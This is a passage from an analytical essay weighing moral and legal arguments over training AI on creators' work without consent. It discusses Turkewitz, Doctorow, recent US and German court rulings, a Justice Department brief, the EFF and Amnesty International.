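Doctorow (2024), a novelist and digital-rights activist, argued in the May essay *AI “Art” and Uncanniness* that a right to refuse training would do little for artists, because stronger parties would make them sign it away. He reports that big game studios already require voice actors to begin each recording session by granting permission to train an AI on their voices. He compares this to sampling, the use of snippets of old records in new ones. Early hip-hop musicians sampled freely, but musicians now generally need a licence from one of three big labels. The licence costs perhaps $500, which comes out of the musician's advance and typically goes to the label, not to the artist on the old record.

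Doctorow would change labour law instead, so that a union could bargain with all the major employers in an industry at once, as Hollywood's screenwriters did in 2023. If legislators do amend copyright, he prefers collective licences that nobody can bargain away.

This is persuasive as a prediction about pay, but it answers Turkewitz's claim about choice less well, since the illustrator owns her copyrights and has signed nothing away. She also has no employer to bargain with, and neither do many other artists. Selhi (2024) reports in *AI and Artists* that over 70% of British visual artists work freelance. Better labour law and a consent rule could exist together. Still, Doctorow's example of voice actors shows that a consent rule would have to require more than a signature. An actor who would lose the job by saying no is hardly free to refuse, so by Turkewitz's own standard the actor's permission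 should not count.

The remaining difficulty is that creators often don't own their work. Pasquale and Sun say they are "agnostic" about whether authors, owners or both should be able to refuse, and suggest that legislators could look to past debates about moral rights, which some countries let authors keep after selling a copyright. Turkewitz doesn't address the problem in the review, where he writes of "licensing one's works". Under his treaty argument, the copyright owner's consent is enough, even if the creator objects.

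Some companies have begun to involve artists. Axios describes Suno's new deals as the start of products in which artists can choose to take part and get paid. But the labels negotiate the terms. Manatt's *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*, a law firm's commentary on similar deals, raises the question of whether a label would keep an artist's AI income to pay off the artist's debt to it. Under the argument from dignity, a company would need the artist's permission as well as the label's.

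## 2025 and 2026: the moral claim after courts ruled on AI training

Around the time of these music deals, US judges began to rule on whether AI developers need a licence to train on copyrighted work. In two prominent cases, trial judges accepted a fair use defence from companies that had trained chatbots on books. In a third, an appeals court rejected the defence from a company that had built a legal research tool. None of these courts decided whether it is morally wrong to train on a writer's work without her consent.

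### What the courts decided

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on their books was fair use because its purpose, building a system that writes new text, was so different from that of the books. He likened the authors' fear of competition to a complaint about "training schoolchildren to write well". The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their work. Alsup also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. But he held that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by keeping more than 7 million pirated books, which it might not use for training, in a central library.

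Anthropic then faced a trial over the piracy, with possible damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. A judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. By then, authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books. Some copyright owners opted out and are suing separately.

Anthropic's settlement paid authors for the pirating of their books, not for training on them. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that bought a second-hand copy of each book, scanned it and trained on the scan would have owed the authors nothing, even if, like Anthropic, it never asked their permission. The settlement also worked like an opt-out, since an eligible author who did nothing gave up the right to sue over the piracy.

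Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman. He agreed that training was "highly transformative", meaning it put the books to a very different use, and he found no evidence that Meta's Llama models had hurt the authors' sales. He wrote that these authors had "made the wrong arguments", and he warned that training would often not be fair use, because people could use AI to "flood the market" with competing books, even ones that copied nothing. He expected developers would generally have to pay.

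Chhabria's warning resembles Turkewitz's complaint that creators are helping to train their own replacements. But the warning concerns lost income, so it would not help an author whose sales held up. The authors have asked for permission to appeal, and their claim that Meta shared pirated books with other downloaders is still pending. Chhabria has set the first trial in the related cases, over a claim by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, for 3 May 2027.

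The third case involved an older kind of AI. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points in a court's opinion. The start-up Ross Intelligence wanted to train a search tool on Westlaw's material, but Thomson Reuters refused to license it to a competitor. Ross then got training material based on the headnotes through a contractor. A trial judge ruled against Ross in February 2025, and the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision on 29 September 2026. It called the use "minimally transformative at best", because Ross had used the headnotes to build a rival research service. The court said that this was not a generative AI case. Ross has asked for a rehearing by the full court.

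European law has no general fair use rule, and a German court reached a different result on different grounds. GEMA, a society that manages songwriters' rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. In November 2025 the Munich regional court ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, that this counted as copying, and that the European exception for text and data mining didn't cover it. OpenAI could still appeal. The court rejected GEMA's separate claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them, which was the part of the case closest to an argument from dignity.

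### The Justice Department's brief

On 1 September 2026 the US Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI in a group of lawsuits brought by the *New York Times* and others. It was apparently the first time the federal government had taken a side in the AI training cases. The brief is only advisory, but judges may give the government's view some weight.

The Department argued that judges should assess training and output as separate uses. Training reveals nothing to the public, so by itself it cannot replace a newspaper article. If ChatGPT later reproduces an article, a court can deal with that output on its own. The Department rejected Chhabria's theory because copyright protects an author's expression and does not shield authors from competition by dissimilar works. It gave the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences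 worked. It said that under Chhabria's logic she would have owed Hemingway for everything she later published.

This argument also compares AI training to human learning, and it leaves out the same difference in scale that Chhabria had already pointed out in reply to Alsup's comparison to teaching schoolchildren to write.

The Department also argued that licence fees would favour the richest AI companies and the newspapers with the largest archives, and would help foreign competitors. The fees might well have these effects, which would be reasons to doubt that licensing is good policy. But a reporter could still have reason to object when OpenAI uses her articles without asking.

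### Turkewitz's posts in autumn 2025

In autumn 2025, after the first two chatbot rulings, Turkewitz was still writing about consent. In one public post, he asked how consent fit with Meta's plan to remove "frictions". Asking for permission is a friction because it takes time and people may say no. That is a drawback for a company in a hurry, but a creator who can refuse has a reason to want the company to slow down.

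Another post attacks the opt-out for Sora 2, a video generator that OpenAI released at the end of September 2025. Press reports said that users would be able to make videos with a studio's characters unless the studio objected, whereas living people had to agree before their faces could be used. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised copyright owners more control, closer to the rule for faces. The dispute was about what Sora 2 would show and not directly about training, so the post extends Turkewitz's demand for consent to the system's output. OpenAI's rule for faces helps his case, because it shows that a developer can ask first when it thinks the interest is important enough. But the new controls were for copyright owners, so an animator who had drawn a character for a studio would still have no say.

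Turkewitz has also pinned an extract from an essay in which he objects to treating art as "fungible", or interchangeable, information. The objection fits AI training well, since a developer usually needs a great many books but no particular one. It also suggests a reply to the argument that removing one illustrator's pictures would make no noticeable difference to an image generator. She may object because the company treats her pictures as interchangeable, in which case the small effect of removing them doesn't answer her objection.

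Still, treating works as interchangeable isn't always disrespectful. A library charges the same fine for a late poetry book as for a late cookbook, and the Anthropic settlement set roughly the same amount for every book because valuing nearly half a million separately would have taken years. Turkewitz's argument therefore also depends on the claim that the company should have asked before using the work.

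### Whether training can be wrong when it is legal

Turkewitz's arguments suggest that he thinks training without consent is wrong whatever courts decide, but he does not state this as a general principle in the letter or these posts. In the letter he concedes that fair use may cover some training, but his objection about dignity doesn't depend on how much. His complaints in the posts about how companies treat creators would make sense whether or not the companies had broken the law. But he relies heavily on treaties in the 2024 review, so he may simply think that judges who accept fair use have misread the law, and would welcome a ruling the other way as proof that he was right.

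The inferred principle is sound, because judges deciding fair use don't decide whether it was wrong to ignore a creator's refusal. None of the four factors they weigh concerns what the author wanted. In 1989 the rap group 2 Live Crew asked to parody Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman". The publisher refused, and the group released its parody anyway. In 1994 the Supreme Court said that the refusal did not count against fair use.

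US copyright law also has a different aim from the human right that Turkewitz invokes. The Justice Department quoted the Supreme Court's 1991 statement that copyright's primary objective "is not to reward the labor of authors" but to promote progress. A judge can conclude that training serves progress without considering whether it respects the author's dignity. The Kadrey ruling is an even weaker guide to the morality of training, because the authors lost partly for lack of evidence that had no bearing on whether Meta asked for their consent.

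For the same reason, a defeat for an AI company cannot prove Turkewitz right. Ross lost largely because it was building a competitor to Westlaw. It might have won, still without consent, if it had used the same headnotes for a purpose that did not threaten Thomson Reuters' business. Thomson Reuters is also a company, and on the UN Committee's reading companies have no human right in their material. A Thomson Reuters spokesperson said that Westlaw's content "cannot be used without our consent", meaning the company's consent, not that of the editors who wrote the headnotes.

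Copyright law can also change faster than people's moral views. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that companies could put songs on player-piano rolls without paying the composers, because a roll was not a copy of the sheet music. Congress changed the rule the next year. If using a composer's tune without payment was unfair after the change, it was probably unfair before it too.

A critic could object that this separates morality from law too neatly. A farmer's claim to a field depends partly on property law, and perhaps an author's claim to control copies does too. If the law has never given novelists control over training, then a company that trains on a novel takes nothing that belonged to the novelist. This objection has some force, because we can't work out from dignity alone that copyright should last for 70 years after death, or that a reviewer may quote two paragraphs but not two chapters.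 People need a shared rule for such things, and following one that legislators or courts have fairly settled is at least a partial defence.

Turkewitz can answer that his claim was never only about property. Someone can wrong a person without breaking a property rule, for example by buying a friend's private letters from a dealer and publishing them. But this answer works only if dignity includes a say over AI training, and he argues for that premise less than for any other. The rulings neither strengthen nor weaken it, though court evidence about lost sales can help test his factual claim that AI systems will take creators' livelihoods.

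### Fair use as a moral good

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, sees fair use as a protection for the public, not just a legal defence for companies. In August 2026, it and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, filed a joint brief in another AI training case. They argued that copyright exists to prevent infringement, not creative competition, and that judges would obstruct useful tools if they let speculative fears about competition decide fair use.

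The EFF also argued that people have panicked about new technology before. Film studios fought the video recorder, portrait artists feared the camera, and the composer John Philip Sousa warned in 1906 that the player piano and the gramophone would destroy music. But photography made portraits more popular and led to photojournalism. In the EFF's view, using copyright to protect established owners from such changes helps neither the public nor individual artists.

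This can be turned into a strong moral argument against Turkewitz. A power to refuse always limits what other people may do, and many of those people have no part in the dispute. A deaf student may rely on software that captions lectures, and a nurse may use a translation system to talk to a patient. Developers train both on other people's words. If enough owners refused or could not be found, the student and the nurse would lose important tools so that others could keep control of their texts. A new filmmaker who can't afford a crew might lose the tool that lets her make a first film.

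In the Ross case, the right to refuse that Turkewitz defends as a matter of personal dignity protected a large company from a start-up. Court opinions belong to the public, but Thomson Reuters was able to deny its competitor the headnotes, or summaries, that help lawyers search them. The Authors Alliance, a group of writers that supports wide access to knowledge, criticised the appeals court for protecting headnotes that follow the opinions so closely. It argued that the court had misapplied the rule against owning an idea that people can express in only a few ways.

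Turkewitz can reasonably reply that much of what fair use traditionally protects is a person doing something with a work, such as recording a film to watch later or mocking a song. A consent rule for commercial generative AI wouldn't restrict those uses. It could also include exceptions for captions, translation and research, which would protect the student and the nurse. The filmmaker could still use a video generator if its developer had trained it on work from people who agreed. A tool's benefit to the public doesn't show that people had to contribute their work to it, just as a hospital's benefit to the public doesn't entitle it to free beds.

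However, the comparison with beds and the history of the player piano both support requiring payment more than requiring consent. Sousa wanted composers to be paid, and the 1909 law largely achieved that. A composer could decide whether to allow a first recording, but after that anyone else could record the song for two cents a copy. This was an early form of the statutory licensing that Shaheed recommended a century later. The EFF's example is therefore awkward for companies that want to pay nothing, but it is no better for Turkewitz, because Congress protected composers' income while taking away most of their power to refuse.

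The EFF's case is strong against requiring consent for all AI training, but weaker against requiring it only for commercial systems that generate the same kinds of work they were trained on. A handful of refusals might make a translation system impossible for a language with few published books, whereas a company that wants to generate advertising jingles could ask thousands of composers.

### Amnesty's objection from privacy

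In a 2026 briefing on generative AI, Amnesty International makes a similar complaint on human rights grounds. It objects that developers collect huge amounts of material from the internet, often without the knowledge or consent of the people it came from, "such as social media users and artists". It concludes that systems based on unlawful scraping (the automated copying of material from websites) depend on "mass invasions of privacy by design" and are incompatible with human rights law, and it calls for a ban on them. As an alternative, it points to smaller, specialised models that developers can build without such scraping.

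The briefing mentions artists, but its legal analysis covers privacy, equality, and freedom of expression and thought, with no section on authors' interests. So a teenager whose holiday photographs end up in a training set has a clear case under Amnesty's argument, even if nobody would call the photographs art. The bird illustrator has a weaker case because she published her paintings for anyone to see, and a picture of a wren contains almost nothing private about her.

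An argument from privacy also avoids one difficulty in Turkewitz's argument, because a singer who sells her copyright to a label keeps her right to privacy. But neither argument covers everyone affected by a single picture. If a photographer freely agrees to let a company train on her pictures of a street market, the company has met Turkewitz's demand without asking the people in the pictures for consent.
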